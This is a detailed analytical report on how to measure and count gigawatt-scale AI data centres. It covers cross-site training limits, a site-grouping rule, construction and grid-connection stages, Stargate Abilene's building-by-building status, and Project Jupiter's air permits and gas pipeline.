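The first effect of distance is delay. Light travels through glass at about 200,000 km per second, so a signal takes at least 5.6 milliseconds to get from Atlanta to Wisconsin, and longer if the fibre follows an indirect route. Over 10 km it takes 0.05 milliseconds. Designers also try to reduce much smaller delays within a building. Data Center Frontier's *Microsoft’s Fairwater Atlanta and the Rise of the Distributed AI Supercomputer* explains that even tens of metres of extra fibre add measurable delay, and that Microsoft arranges its racks in three dimensions to keep the cables short.

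How much this delay matters depends on how engineers divide the job. Suppose a model has 100 layers and the chips sharing each layer exchange results four times whenever a batch of text passes through it. If those chips were in different states, they would wait at least 2.2 seconds per pass. But if each site trains its own copy of the model and the two exchange corrections once per step, the round trip takes about 11 milliseconds, which is negligible in a step of several seconds. Converge Digest's warning that even microsecond delays can stall a whole training job is therefore fair for the first arrangement but not the second.

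Bandwidth is the bigger obstacle for the second arrangement. Training a model with 1.8 trillion weights produces 3.6 terabytes of corrections per step, at two bytes per correction. Even if a site combines its own corrections before sending them, the transfer would take 29 seconds over a link of one terabit per second. Finishing it in one second would require 29 terabits per second in each direction. Engineers can overlap some of the transfer with other calculations, or exchange corrections less often and let the copies of the model diverge in between.

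Meta's *Building Prometheus* (2026) reports that the layer of switches joining buildings and regions can carry 16 to 48 petabits (thousands of terabits) per second between a pair of regions, enough for 20,000 to 60,000 GPUs to send at their full 800 gigabits per second. Within a region, a group of machines can typically send about 4.5 times as much data as its links to this layer can carry (an oversubscription of 4.5 to 1). If all the machines sent data out of the group at once, each GPU would get about 180 gigabits per second. Parts of the "single machine" are therefore joined by slower links, and Meta has to plan jobs around them. Meta also limits how far the machines can be from these switches, and uses switches with larger buffers on the long links because more data is in transit there at any moment.

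Synchronisation is the third problem, because a fault anywhere stops the whole job. Lee and colleagues report that Meta had one interruption per 47,000 GPU-hours while training its Muse Wonder models at Prometheus. At that rate, a job on 100,000 GPUs would stop about every 28 minutes, and one on a million GPUs about every three minutes. Meta still kept "goodput", the share of a run that goes into useful work, above 85 percent in pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from text. It has since lengthened the average interval between interruptions to 54,000 GPU-hours. A second site adds its own faults and those of the fibre connecting the two sites.

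Companies clearly intend to train across greater distances. Pilz and colleagues expected power shortages to push them to do so, and Meta plans to spread AI work over regions hundreds of kilometres apart, according to Fierce Network's *To Meta, data centers are the new consumer electronics*. It is less clear what they have done so far. In Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta*, general manager Alistair Speirs describes "a network of sites supporting that one job". But Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) says that training has changed from a single job into a range of workloads, including pre-training, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and synthetic data generation, and that the network lets Microsoft allocate these among its sites.

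The second description is the more plausible account of everyday use. In reinforcement learning, for example, one site can generate answers while another updates the model, which requires much less synchronisation. The sites would then contribute to the same model without ever running one synchronised job. Whether that makes them one cluster is partly a matter of taste, but a tracker should not treat it as evidence that all 1,005 MW can run such a job.

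### Who is using the chips

Even a campus with one owner and one network may never give all its chips to a single job. TechInformed reports that Fairwater's network serves OpenAI, Microsoft's "superintelligence" team and Microsoft's AI assistant, Copilot. Training and answering Copilot users compete for the same chips. Epoch AI lists OpenAI and Microsoft as likely users of both Fairwater sites but doesn't give their shares. AI companies often keep their rental deals secret, so Epoch AI sometimes cannot tell who uses a data centre or how much of it they use.

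Campuses can also mix AI with ordinary cloud computing. According to Data Center Richness, SemiAnalysis estimated in early 2026 that Google's Columbus sites had more than a gigawatt of computing capacity, of which only about 500 MW was for AI. Counting the whole campus would have doubled the apparent size of the AI cluster.

Two more buildings are going up on the Atlanta campus, and Epoch AI doesn't know whether Microsoft will occupy them. If another company moves in, the campus would still have a single facility operator, QTS, but no longer a single hardware owner. Epoch AI's rule requires only one of these, so read literally it would count both companies' chips as one data centre. So far, Epoch AI has left the new buildings out of its total.

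"Training cluster" is therefore often an inference from size. An owner would hardly build such fast links between buildings just to answer chatbot queries, so the inference is reasonable, but it needs support from at least one of the following:

- **A technical account that ties a named model to the site.** Meta's is the best of the ones here. It states that the first phase of Prometheus trained the Muse models and gives failure rates for the runs. To show that one job spanned the site, it would also have to give the number of GPUs in the largest job and the buildings they were in.
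- **Network specifications.** Bandwidth and oversubscription between buildings show whether a shared job is practical. They don't show that anyone has run one.
- **Power readings.** Chips on the same job work and pause together, so separate buildings that rise and fall in step are probably sharing one. This needs precisely synchronised readings several times a second, and owners are learning to flatten the signal. Microsoft uses on-site energy storage, limits on the GPUs and filler workloads at Fairwater to counter the swings, according to Converge Digest's *Microsoft details network silicon and data center architecture*.
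- **A model too large for one building.** At 35 percent of peak, a single tent at Prometheus would need more than nine months for a run the size of Grok 4's. A company that finished such a run at Prometheus in three must have used several buildings. The argument fails if some of the computing could have happened at another site.

### A rule that trackers can apply

Since outsiders can check ownership and distance far more often than they can check networks, the main count should rest on the first two. A workable version of Epoch AI's rule would be:

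1. Group the buildings that contain AI chips belonging to one company, whoever owns the buildings.
2. Count a group as one site only if no two of its buildings are more than 10 km apart. Measuring from each building to its nearest neighbour would let a chain of buildings stretch across a whole state.
3. Add up the IT power of the AI halls, leaving out ordinary cloud halls and power plants, including a plant across a state line.
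4. Record links to other sites separately, with a combined total and the evidence for it. Move that total into the main count only when there is good evidence that one synchronised job ran across the sites.

Under this rule, Prometheus is one site of 676 MW, Google has four sites and Microsoft has two. The number of gigawatt sites by IT power in late November 2026 stays at two, Colossus 2 and New Carlisle. Fairwater is listed in the separate column at 1,005 MW.

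The rule will understate Microsoft's position if Fairwater does run single jobs across both sites. Any correction may come late, because companies can start running jobs across sites without any visible construction. The 10 km limit has no physical basis, since a network would work almost as well over 12 km, but it can change totals substantially, for example by determining whether Colossus 1 and Colossus 2 count together. Grouping by chip owner also separates neighbouring halls that one AI company rents from two suppliers, even if the company uses them as one machine. Finally, some campuses will count as gigawatt clusters even though their buildings have never worked on the same job.

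## The stages from announcement to full load

On 24 March 2026, four of the eight buildings at Stargate Abilene looked finished in satellite images, but only two were fully operational, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* (2026). A tracker who counted all four would have put the site's IT power at 412 MW instead of 206 MW. A count of gigawatt sites therefore also depends on how complete a building has to be before it counts.

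A large AI site usually goes through fourteen stages.

| Stage | What exists at the end of it | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Announcement | A public plan, often with a capacity and a date | The customer, money or power may be missing |
| 2. Control of the land | A purchase, lease or option to buy | The grid nearby may have no room |
| 3. Grid request | An application with a peak demand and a start date | The developer may withdraw |
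| 4. Study | An estimate of what the grid can carry, and when | Another large project nearby can force a new study |
| 5. Signed agreement | Commitments to build and pay for the connection | Grid upgrades can run late |
| 6. Permits | Permission to build and to run generators | Appeals or new rules can stop work |
| 7. Land clearing | Level ground and access roads | The customer or lender can pull out |
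| 8. Building shell | Frame, walls and roof | Chillers and electrical equipment can arrive late |
| 9. Substation | Transformers and switches in place | The line or the grid operator's approval may be missing |
| 10. First live supply | Voltage at the site | Equipment inside the buildings is untested |
| 11. Commissioning tests | Power and cooling systems that have carried a full load | The chips can be late |
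| 12. Racks | Computers in place and cabled | Leaks, bad links and faulty parts |
| 13. First workload | Some chips doing useful work | Most of the building may still be empty |
| 14. Ramp to full load | All the planned capacity available | The grid operator may cap demand |

The order of the stages varies, and they overlap. Abilene's first substation dates from 2022, two years before anyone cleared ground for the AI buildings. OpenAI and its partners announced the Stargate project in January 2025, almost eight months after the clearing began. A site with its own gas turbines can also have power before its grid connection is ready.

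The early stages can take most of a year without adding any capacity. Contractors began clearing land at another Stargate site, 20 km from Abilene, on 1 August 2025. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford* (2026) records that steel framing had only just started by mid-January and that the first building was getting its roof in mid-April, when the site's IT power was still zero.

A project can also stop after construction has begun. Crusoe, the developer of Abilene, paused work on a 1.8 GW campus in Cheyenne, Wyoming, in June 2026. Crusoe said the client had asked for the pause, according to ServerNews' *Crusoe набрала контрактов почти на 5 ГВт ИИ ЦОД* (2026), a Russian report that cites Bloomberg. Collins (2026) reported in *Crusoe said it had “paused” a plan to build a Wyoming data center* that Crusoe had failed to win customers including Google. On either account, the site lacked a committed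 user, which satellite images would not have shown.

Sometimes a project's intended user changes but construction goes ahead. Crusoe planned an expansion at Abilene for OpenAI and Oracle, the cloud company that owns the chips there. Microsoft later took over the expansion, and Epoch AI's *Crusoe Abilene Expansion* (2026) projects that it will have 672 MW of IT power in late 2027. A tracker who deleted the expansion when OpenAI dropped out would have missed this planned capacity.

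### Permission to connect

Texas has a well-documented example of the grid stages. ERCOT, which runs the grid in most of the state, has special rules for sites with a peak demand of at least 75 MW. ERCOT's *Questions and Answers About the Large Load Interconnection Process* (2025) describes these rules as of December 2025.

The customer applies to the company that owns the local transmission lines. The application includes a schedule, called a load commissioning plan, with the size and date of each increase in demand. The transmission company then studies whether the new load would overload any equipment, whether the grid would stay stable after a fault, and how large the current would be in a short circuit. Some sites also need a study of harmful oscillations between their equipment and the grid.

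ERCOT reviews the results and confirms how much load the grid can serve by the requested date. If the full load needs new lines or transformers, the transmission company and the customer revise the schedule to allow for them. A gigawatt site can therefore receive its first power long before the grid can supply the full gigawatt.

In its review, ERCOT has ten business days to produce the preliminary report, which it can extend by twenty, and another ten to produce the final report. The customer then has 180 days to meet conditions that include signing the agreements, providing financial security and telling the transmission company to start building. If the customer misses that deadline, ERCOT can begin cancelling the project. Studies can also go out of date. Many requests are for a gigawatt or more, so a single new project nearby can change the results and mean the study has to be repeated.

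Repeated studies were one reason to change the process. On 18 June 2026 the state regulator approved a system that studies large loads together, because there were too many requests to study adequately one at a time, according to Texas RE's *Large Load Development*. ERCOT (2026) describes itself as the first grid operator of its kind in the country to allocate capacity this way. The first group, Batch Zero, closed on 31 August 2026, and its members should learn their allocations on 9 April 2027, according to *PGRR145 / NPRR1325 · the batch study process*, a page on lli-radar, a site that compiles ERCOT's records. A project that depends on Batch Zero therefore had no assured grid capacity at the start of December 2026, even if its buildings looked complete.

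Before a site that has passed the studies can switch on, it must have working instruments that report its demand, be included in ERCOT's computer model of the grid, and have protection against any oscillations the studies found. ERCOT also checks whether the site's computers would stay connected through a brief dip in voltage. If this check finds a problem, ERCOT may still let the site switch on, but with a limit. ERCOT (2026) warned in a notice that even sites included in its last interim check were not guaranteed a connection by 30 June. Later sites have to pass a quarterly stability assessment.

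Limits on a site's demand continue after it has power. When a planned grid upgrade is complete, the transmission company needs ERCOT's written approval before the customer can increase its demand.

### What energising a site involves

Engineers energise equipment by closing the switch that connects it to a live line. The equipment then has voltage, like a wall socket with nothing plugged in. Power is voltage multiplied by current, so the equipment delivers no power until something draws current.

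At a large data centre, transformers in the substation reduce the voltage from more than 100,000 volts to tens of thousands. Cables carry the power to each building, where smaller transformers reduce it to a few hundred volts for the battery systems and racks. Engineers test the insulation and the protective relays, then energise one section at a time, starting from the grid. A transformer draws a brief surge of current when it is first energised. After that, with no load connected, it uses well under 1 percent of its rated power. A gigawatt substation can be fully energised while delivering almost no power to the buildings.

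Technicians run commissioning tests before the servers are installed. They connect load banks, which are large electric heaters that draw as much power as the servers will and give off the same heat. They then cut the power supply to see whether the batteries and generators take over and whether the cooling keeps up. A hall can therefore pass this test at full power with no AI chips in the building.

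| | Live substation | Test with artificial load | Working cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voltage at the site | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Power draw | Close to zero | Up to full load, for hours or days | Typically 60–80 percent of capacity on average, for months |
| Cooling | Off or idling | Running hard | Running hard |
| AI chips | Not needed | Not needed | Installed and networked |

A substation looks the same from above whether or not it is live, and chillers give off heat whether they are cooling load banks or GPUs. Peak demand can also fail to distinguish testing from operation. If technicians test a 100 MW hall at full load for one day, the month's peak is 100 MW, as high as it would be if the hall were full of GPUs in use. The month's energy use is a better guide. The test uses 2,400 megawatt-hours, while a cluster averaging 70 MW would use 50,400 in thirty days.

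Load banks also draw constant power, without the swings of an unsmoothed training job. After the racks arrive, technicians usually run demanding programs on them for days to expose weak parts. From outside, these tests look much like real work because the chips are computing, even though the output isn't used.

### "Operational", "active" and "observed"

Organisations differ on when a built site counts as working. Epoch AI measures build times using a "first operational" date, which is the first indication of live electrical load or operation. It infers this date from documents or from images of a finished building with cooling and power equipment. By default, it assumes 150 days between the completion of the roof and this date, for interior work, racks and networking. If the cooling or power supply isn't in place by then, it waits for evidence of both. A site can meet this definition before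 the building is full and without proof that any chips are working. Epoch AI's record for Abilene uses a stricter standard, "fully operational", which also allows time for the racks to fill up.

Epoch AI notes that companies also differ in how they date a site. Some use the date it first draws power, and others use the date its computers first come online.

CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing, reports "active" and "contracted" power. According to its filings, it had more than 250,000 GPUs running at the end of 2024, supported by more than 360 MW of active power. That is about 1,440 watts per GPU, close to the 1,400 watts of IT power that an H100 needs, so "active" seems to describe installed and working computers, not just buildings with power. Contracted power is what the company has arranged to receive from suppliers, and it expected to "roll out" the total over several years. In CoreWeave's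 *Q3 2025 Earnings Call* (2025), chief executive Michael Intrator said that more than a gigawatt of contracted capacity was still available to sell to customers.

| Date | Active (GW) | Contracted (GW) | Active share |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 0.36 | 1.3 | 28% |
| September 2025 | 0.59 | 2.9 | 20% |
| June 2026 | 1.5 | 3.7 | 41% |
| September 2026 | 1.7 | 4.6 | 37% |

The June 2026 figures come from The Energy Mag. The September figures come from Global Data Center Hub's *CoreWeave's $2.1B in Customer Advances Topped Its Operating Cash Flow* (2026), which gives both as minimums. In the third quarter, CoreWeave signed contracts for more than 900 MW and activated about 200 MW. It raised its revenue and profit forecasts but still expected just over 1.85 GW to be active at the end of the year.

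The series gives a rough idea of the delay between contract and operation. Contracted power was 1.3 GW at the end of 2024, and active power reached that level in the second quarter of 2026, 15 to 18 months later. Some of the original capacity could have taken longer, because capacity contracted later may have started operating first.

None of this implies that CoreWeave has a gigawatt cluster. CoreWeave's *2025 Annual Report* gives 850 MW of active power across 43 data centres, an average of about 20 MW each.

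CoreWeave's delays in late 2025 also show why a power contract is weak evidence of progress. A developer building for CoreWeave fell behind, and the value of equipment not yet in service rose by $2.8 billion in a quarter, to $6.9 billion. According to Alpha Spread's summary of the call, CoreWeave's management said that power was available and blamed the construction of powered shells, which are buildings with a power supply but no computers.

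Capacity can also be energised well before the customer starts paying for it. Rallies' *CoreWeave Energizes 350MW, Eyes Full 590MW by 2027 Despite $35B Capex Forecast* reports 350 MW energised under one twelve-year agreement, of which nearly 200 MW was being billed. The agreement appears to be CoreWeave's lease from the data-centre owner Core Scientific. The article gives little detail, but this gap is normal because customers usually pay only after they accept the finished capacity.

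ERCOT publishes separate totals for load it has approved and load it has observed in use. Its *Large Load Interconnection Status Update* (2026), dated 13 March, applies "observed energized" to projects that have approval and are fully operational. That total is the sum of each site's highest demand so far, even if the peaks fell on different days. "Approved to energize but not operational" covers sites that have permission but don't appear to be running. The totals cover all large loads, including cryptocurrency miners.

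lli-radar's *ERCOT · Large-load interconnection · the public record* takes two totals from ERCOT's March figures: 9,042 MW approved to energise and 3,883 MW observed. Only 43 percent of the approved load had therefore shown up on the grid. The other 57 percent probably includes sites that had not started, sites still installing computers and sites that asked for more than they will use.

The observed total of 3,883 MW is lower than the 5,302 MW ERCOT had reported in November 2025, but a sum of all-time peaks cannot fall unless the list of projects or the method changes. The lower figure may be the highest demand the sites reached at the same moment, which would be less than the sum of their separate peaks. Until ERCOT explains the difference, the two numbers are not good evidence of a decline in load.

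A measured peak is still much better evidence than an approval, but it doesn't show whether the power went to computing or to a commissioning test. A single day of testing with load banks could in principle set a site's record.

### Stargate Abilene, building by building

Each of Abilene's eight buildings has 103 MW of IT power. The dates for full operation below are Epoch AI's estimates, and the last column gives the evidence for them.

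| Building | Earlier sign of progress | Fully operational | Basis for the date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chillers in place, 28 June 2025 | 26 September 2025 | Satellite image and Crusoe's announcement |
| 2 | Construction equipment still outside, 26 September 2025 | 24 December 2025 | Completion date in a state filing |
| 3 | All cooling and power equipment apparently in place, 15 January 2026 | 23 May 2026 | One month after a post by Oracle |
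| 4 | Roof complete, 26 September 2025 | 23 May 2026 | Same |
| 5 | Light construction work, 24 March 2026 | 10 September 2026 | Oracle's statement to investors |
| 6 | No chillers yet, 24 March 2026 | 10 September 2026 | Same |
| 7 | Roof complete, interior work under way, 28 July 2026 | 1 November 2026 | Extrapolation from Building 3 |
| 8 | Frame complete, November 2025 | 1 November 2026 | Same |

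Land clearing for the first two buildings began on 31 May 2024. The first Nvidia GB200 racks arrived in June 2025, although interior work was due to continue until September. Epoch AI judged three months long enough to install 50,000 GPUs in Building 1, which is about 700 racks, or nearly eight a day.

Crusoe announced on 30 September 2025 that the first phase of its Abilene campus was live. *Crusoe's Abilene Data Center Campus is Officially Live* (Oladimeji, 2025) described both of the phase's buildings as operational. Converge Digest's *Crusoe Energizes Abilene Data Center Online with Oracle and NVIDIA GB200 Racks* called the phase "energized" and reported early training and inference work there. Data Center Map's *Crusoe Abilene Stargate Campus* changed the status of the whole campus to operational. Epoch AI counted only Building 1 as operational, because trucks and construction equipment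 were still parked around Building 2. Depending on the source, the campus's operational capacity on the same day was 103 MW, 206 MW or its full planned capacity.

Cleanview's *Stargate Abilene* also dates the energisation of the first 200 MW to September 2025, but this is better understood as the month the companies announced it. Oracle was already running computers by the time of the announcement, so some circuits must have been live earlier.

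w.media's *Crusoe tops off final AI data center in Abilene, Texas* (2025) reported that the eighth building's frame had reached its full height by 18 November. Epoch AI counts only one of the site's eight buildings as working at that point.

By 24 March 2026, Buildings 3 and 4 and the site's gas power plant looked complete from above, and the date given for Building 4 in a regulatory filing had passed. However, far fewer cars were parked beside these buildings than beside the first two, which Epoch AI took as a hint that Buildings 3 and 4 were still ramping up.

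The number of operational buildings in Abilene was easy to overestimate. An April 2026 version of Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* estimated that four were operational, with 0.6 GW of total facility power. On 22 April Oracle posted that "200MW is already operational" there, which is two buildings' worth. Epoch AI's current record lists two operational buildings until 23 May. That date is a guess that allows one month after Oracle's post. It also gives Buildings 3 and 4 about the same sixteen months from land clearing to operation as Building 1.

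Building 4 gives a rough test of the 150-day assumption. Its roof was complete by 26 September 2025, so the assumption would have put first operation no later than 23 February 2026. Waiting for the rest of the chillers would have moved that date to 24 March at the latest. Oracle's post implies that the building was still not in service four weeks later. The test is not entirely fair, because the assumption is meant to estimate when a building has its first live load, and Building 4 may well have had some by March. But it suggests that the assumption should not be used to decide when to count a building's full capacity.

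Limited electricity supply may have contributed to the delay. The older substation could supply 200 MW, but two buildings need up to 288 MW including cooling, so the site probably needed its gas turbines at times of high demand even before the next two buildings opened. A second substation, with a capacity of 1 GW, was nearly complete in January 2026 and looked complete in July. Epoch AI's record doesn't include the date it went live.

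The best evidence came on 10 September, when Oracle told investors that it had delivered six of the eight buildings to the customer, with 618 MW, or 75 percent of the total. Oracle owns the chips, so "delivered" most likely means that the chips were installed and ready. The buildings could have been ready some weeks before Oracle disclosed this.

Nobody has confirmed the last two. Epoch AI noticed that Building 8 looked about as far along in March as Building 3 had the previous September, and assumed it would need the same seven months to finish. That estimate assumes Building 3 opened in April, but the same record now dates its opening to 23 May. Using the later date, Building 8 would be in operation around 18 November.

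Whether Abilene counts as a gigawatt site by total facility power depends on whether at least one of its last two buildings is working. At a peak PUE of 1.4, the six confirmed buildings need about 865 MW, and a seventh would bring the total to 1,009 MW.

### A status scale

Trackers can avoid most of these problems by giving each building its own status and recording the evidence for it. A scale of seven status levels is enough. It omits commissioning tests because outsiders rarely see them.

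| Status | Meaning | Minimum evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0. Announced | A company has named a place and a capacity | Dated company statement |
| 1. Committed | The developer controls the land and has a power source | Deed or lease, plus a signed grid agreement or generator permit |
| 2. Under construction | Crews have cleared the ground or begun building | Dated image or site visit |
| 3. Equipped | The shell is closed, with cooling and power equipment in place | Image of the roof, chillers and substation |
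| 4. Energised | The building has a live supply | Statement from the utility or owner, or a meter reading |
| 5. Partly operational | Some of the computers are doing useful work | Statement from the chip owner or user |
| 6. Fully operational | All the planned computers are available | Statement of delivered capacity that matches the design |

Each level needs three dates: the last date on which evidence showed that the building had not reached it, the first date on which evidence showed that it had, and a best estimate of when it did. At Abilene, evidence showed that Buildings 3 and 4 had not reached status 6 on 22 April 2026 but had by 10 September, and the best estimate is 23 May. Buildings 7 and 8 had not reached it on 10 September, and no evidence so far shows that they have, but the best estimate is 1 November. A table for the start of December 2026 would therefore list 618 MW at Abilene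 as fully operational and 206 MW as probably fully operational.

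## Reading permits, grid records and company filings

The developer of a large data centre needs permission from several public bodies, and each application creates documents that outsiders can read. Many of these documents appear before any construction is visible from above. They mostly describe plans, which the developer may later change, delay or abandon.

### Finding a site

Epoch AI finds sites through company announcements, news reports, other databases, social media and its own earlier research. For example, its researchers first learned of Amazon's data centres in Mississippi from the New York Times. After reading that some of these were in Madison County, they searched satellite images of the county for freshly cleared land and compared the buildings there with a known Amazon data centre in Indiana.

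Once a tracker knows the county, the next step is to search the county's permit database. Many American local governments put theirs online, and Epoch AI uses AI tools to search them, with some checking by hand.

Searching for a famous tenant's name can fail because developers often apply through companies that exist for one project. For example, Oracle is the tenant of Project Jupiter, a campus in Doña Ana County, New Mexico, but a company called Acoma applied for the campus's first air permits, Yucca Growth Infrastructure applied for the replacement, and Green Chile Ventures is the customer for the campus's gas pipeline.

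Searching by location is more reliable. The New Mexico Environment Department's *Legal Notice and Preliminary Determination for an Air Quality Permit* gives the coordinates of Project Jupiter's power plant to four decimal places, a precision of about ten metres. Public comments in the same file can identify the campus's user. Oracle (2026) wrote to the state in March to support the permits and described itself as the campus's "proud tenant".

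### What each document is good for

| Document | What it fixes | What it only plans | When it appears | How it misleads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air permit | Location, applicant, emission limits | Equipment models, opening date | Before construction of the generators | May cover spares and later phases, or leave out grid power |
| Building and water permits | Location, floor area, approved cooling or plumbing | Completion date | Just before or during construction | May cover one building of many |
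| Tax agreement or public bonds | Parties, tax relief, maximum investment | Spending, jobs, phases | Often before construction | People quote the maximum as if it were the budget |
| Utility and grid filings | Signed commitments, equipment the utility will build | Growth in demand | From years before first power until after it | Speculative requests, missing customer names |
| Pipeline docket | Customer, pipe size, maximum daily gas | Route and opening date, until approval | After the developer chooses gas | Maximum flow is larger than actual use |
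| Securities filing or earnings call | Past spending, signed contracts | Future delivery dates | Weeks after the quarter ends | Company totals hide individual sites |

American data centres normally need an air permit because their backup generators burn diesel, and a site with its own gas turbines needs one for those too. The application is often the most informative single document, and can include blueprints, the number of buildings and the owner's name as well as the generators. An approved permit allows a company to install equipment but doesn't show that the company has bought it. One application for Project Jupiter listed 34 turbines of two models, "depending on availability for purchase".

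Permits for cooling equipment can give a direct measure of size. A document for one of Google's buildings in Omaha lists a cooling-tower flow of 144,480 gallons per minute, enough to remove about 212 MW of heat by the industry's standard conversion. A building permit is weaker evidence of timing. Microsoft paused the second phase of Fairwater Wisconsin in January 2025, and a tracker relying on the approved plans would have kept the old opening date.

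Tax agreements and bonds can produce the largest errors in capacity estimates. In September 2025 the Doña Ana County Commission approved $165 billion in government-backed bonds for Project Jupiter, according to KANW (2025), a New Mexico radio station. Epoch AI estimates that a data centre costs about $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, so $165 billion would pay for 4.3 GW of IT power. Project Jupiter is designed for 2.45 GW in total, including cooling. The approved amount is a ceiling, and it may allow for replacing the chips several times.

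Utility and grid filings show whether anyone has agreed to supply the load. MISO, which runs the grid in much of the central United States, reported new load announcements in 2024, many of them for large data centres. Requests alone are poor evidence that a site will be built, because a developer can request power in several places and build in only one. Texas now asks for proof that the developer controls the land and charges at least $100,000 for a study, which has slowed speculative requests.

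Securities filings are the best source on what a company has already done, because companies face legal penalties for misleading investors. Few filings are as specific about a site as SpaceX's was about Colossus 2. Forecasts on earnings calls are looser, and companies can revise them a quarter later. Contractors and developers sometimes disclose more than the owner. Crusoe's 2024 impact report gave the power capacity and number of GPUs at Abilene, and the construction firm Mortenson has discussed its work on Meta's Hyperion.

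### Why backup generators no longer show peak load

Data centres have traditionally had enough diesel generators to carry the whole site through a power cut. A tracker could take the number of generators from the air permit, subtract the spares and multiply by the power of each. Suppose a permit lists 60 generators of 3 MW, with one spare for every four that the site needs. The other 48 can supply 144 MW, which is a fair estimate of total facility power at peak.

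Epoch AI warns that backup capacity at the largest AI sites is increasingly far below peak load. One likely reason is that a training run can restart from its last checkpoint, so a power cut loses some computing time, whereas at an ordinary data centre it could interrupt a bank or a hospital. Generators for the full load are also expensive and add pollution that the permit has to cover. Microsoft said in *Infinite scale* that the reliable grid supply at Fairwater Atlanta let it do without on-site generation for the GPUs.

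An owner might instead back up only the network, the storage and part of the cooling. If those made up 15 percent of total facility power, the 144 MW in the example would mean a 960 MW site. The same permit could therefore be for a medium-sized cloud data centre or a site close to a gigawatt.

Estimating load by counting diesel generators would give zero for Project Jupiter, a 2.45 GW campus, under Oracle's new design. Lopez (2026), in *Oracle changes power plan for Project Jupiter data center to lower emissions*, reported that the design replaces both the diesel generators and the gas turbines with fuel cells, which produce electricity from gas without burning it.

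The generator count still gives a rough minimum for the site's size, provided the tracker excludes spares and checks that the generators are on site. Tons of pollution are a worse guide, because permits usually limit backup generators to a small number of hours a year.

### Project Jupiter's air permits

Project Jupiter has four large buildings on about 1,400 acres near Santa Teresa, close to the borders with Texas and Mexico. The developer STACK Infrastructure is working on it with Oracle as part of OpenAI's Stargate programme. The original plan was to power the campus from two on-site gas plants, called the East and West microgrids.

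Acoma applied for a separate air permit for each of the two plants. The Albuquerque Journal reported that the plants would have 41 turbines between them, and that one would emit 248.9 tons of nitrogen oxides a year and the other 249.97. At 250 tons, a plant of this kind becomes a major source of pollution and faces a stricter review. Together the two would have emitted almost 499 tons, nearly twice the threshold.

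Colin Cox, a lawyer at the Center for Biological Diversity, argued that the plants were one source. He told Microgrid Knowledge that the developers treated them as separate because a strip of other land lay between them, even though the turbines had one owner and would power one campus. Federal rules generally combine plants that are adjacent and under common control, so the dispute was over much the same question as whether neighbouring buildings make one cluster.

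*Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026), a SemiAnalysis article, gives the fullest account of the state's objection. In December 2025 the New Mexico Environment Department found that the East plant could emit up to 521 tons a year and the West plant up to 388. To meet their proposed limits, the plants would have had to run less or control their pollution better, cutting emissions from those maximums by 52 percent at the East plant and 36 percent at the West. The department considered both limits too close to the threshold to enforce.

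An air permit can limit how much energy a plant generates as well as what equipment it uses. If the East plant had met its limit only by running less, it would have averaged less than half its maximum output, and its nameplate capacity would have greatly overstated the load it could serve all year.

Outsiders could check only part of this. The New Mexico Environmental Law Center complained of large redactions in Acoma's applications, according to *NM Environmental Law Center calls for greater access* (Buffalo's Fire, 2025). The department declared the applications complete on 22 January 2026, which started the formal review but did not approve the plants. More than 7,000 public comments followed. In March the department ordered a public hearing and postponed its decision from 22 April to 21 July, according to News From The States. The developers' public schedule still had the campus starting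 operations in the last quarter of the year.

On 27 April Oracle withdrew both turbine applications and proposed Bloom Energy fuel cells instead. These would emit about 37 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, about a seventh of the limit, which solved the threshold problem. The change also restarted the permit process under a new applicant and permit number, so a tracker who followed only the Acoma files would have seen the withdrawal but not the new application.

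### The pipeline

Fuel cells still need gas, and Transwestern, a pipeline company affiliated with Energy Transfer, had agreed in September 2025 to supply the campus by 15 August 2026. On 29 January it applied to the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which approves interstate gas pipelines. According to the notice in the Federal Register (2026), the pipe would be 17.77 miles long and 24 inches wide, and would cost about $60.2 million. It would carry up to 400,000 dekatherms of gas a day to Green Chile Ventures, which Knuhtsen and colleagues think is probably an Oracle subsidiary.

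The gas figure provides a check on the size of the campus. A dekatherm contains 0.293 megawatt-hours of heat, so the pipeline could deliver about 4.9 GW of heat continuously. Fuel cells that convert half of this to electricity would produce 2.44 GW, almost exactly the campus's design figure. Simple gas turbines, at perhaps 38 percent efficiency, would produce about 1.9 GW. Public Citizen, an advocacy group that opposed the pipeline, put the planned gas generation at nearly 3 GW. The turbines could not all have run at full power on this pipeline, so that figure probably included spares.

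Emissions figures need the same check. News From The States found that the notice for the first fuel-cell design listed permitted greenhouse gas emissions of 10 million tons a year, nearly 30 percent less than for the turbines. At full capacity, the pipeline carries only enough carbon to produce about 8.5 million tons of carbon dioxide a year. The permit application was therefore based on more gas than the pipeline could deliver, and an estimate of the site's electricity use from its permitted emissions would have been too high.

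Transwestern had chosen FERC's fast procedure, in which a pipeline gets automatic approval if nobody protests in time. FERC staff protested on 13 April, the last day allowed. FERC's *Notice of Schedule for the Preparation of an Environmental Assessment* (2026) explains that Transwestern had not supplied a finding from the state's historic preservation office that the pipeline would not harm historic sites. Transwestern did not fix this by the 13 May deadline, so the project moved to a full review under section 7 of the Natural Gas Act.

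The State Land Office had also refused, on 20 March, to let the pipeline cross land that it manages for public institutions. FERC staff asked for an analysis of routes that avoided state land, and Transwestern replied under oath that no workable route existed. These filings led SemiAnalysis to move its estimate of the campus's first power to 2029. On 10 June, however, Oracle told investors that it expected to deliver the campus to its customer in the first half of 2027. Delivery normally comes some months after first power, so the gap between the two forecasts is larger than the dates suggest.

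### What has happened since June 2026

The land commissioner refused the crossing again in July, citing environmental concerns and the small revenue on offer (D’Ammassa, 2026, *NM land commissioner blocks Project Jupiter pipeline again*). FERC's schedule of 24 July called for an environmental assessment by 4 September and decisions by other agencies by 3 December. Neither date was a deadline for FERC's own approval. In August the pipeline's expected opening moved to February 2027, according to Stan (2026, *Pipeline for $165 Billion Oracle Data Center Delayed to Next Year*). By October the state's attorney general was calling FERC's review "inadequate" (Bowling, 2026, *New Mexico AG challenges federal commission’s review*).

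The air permit was also late. At a scheduling meeting in August, a lawyer for Yucca Growth Infrastructure argued that the hearing should happen as soon as possible, saying her client would lose $325 million a month from November (KANW, 2026).

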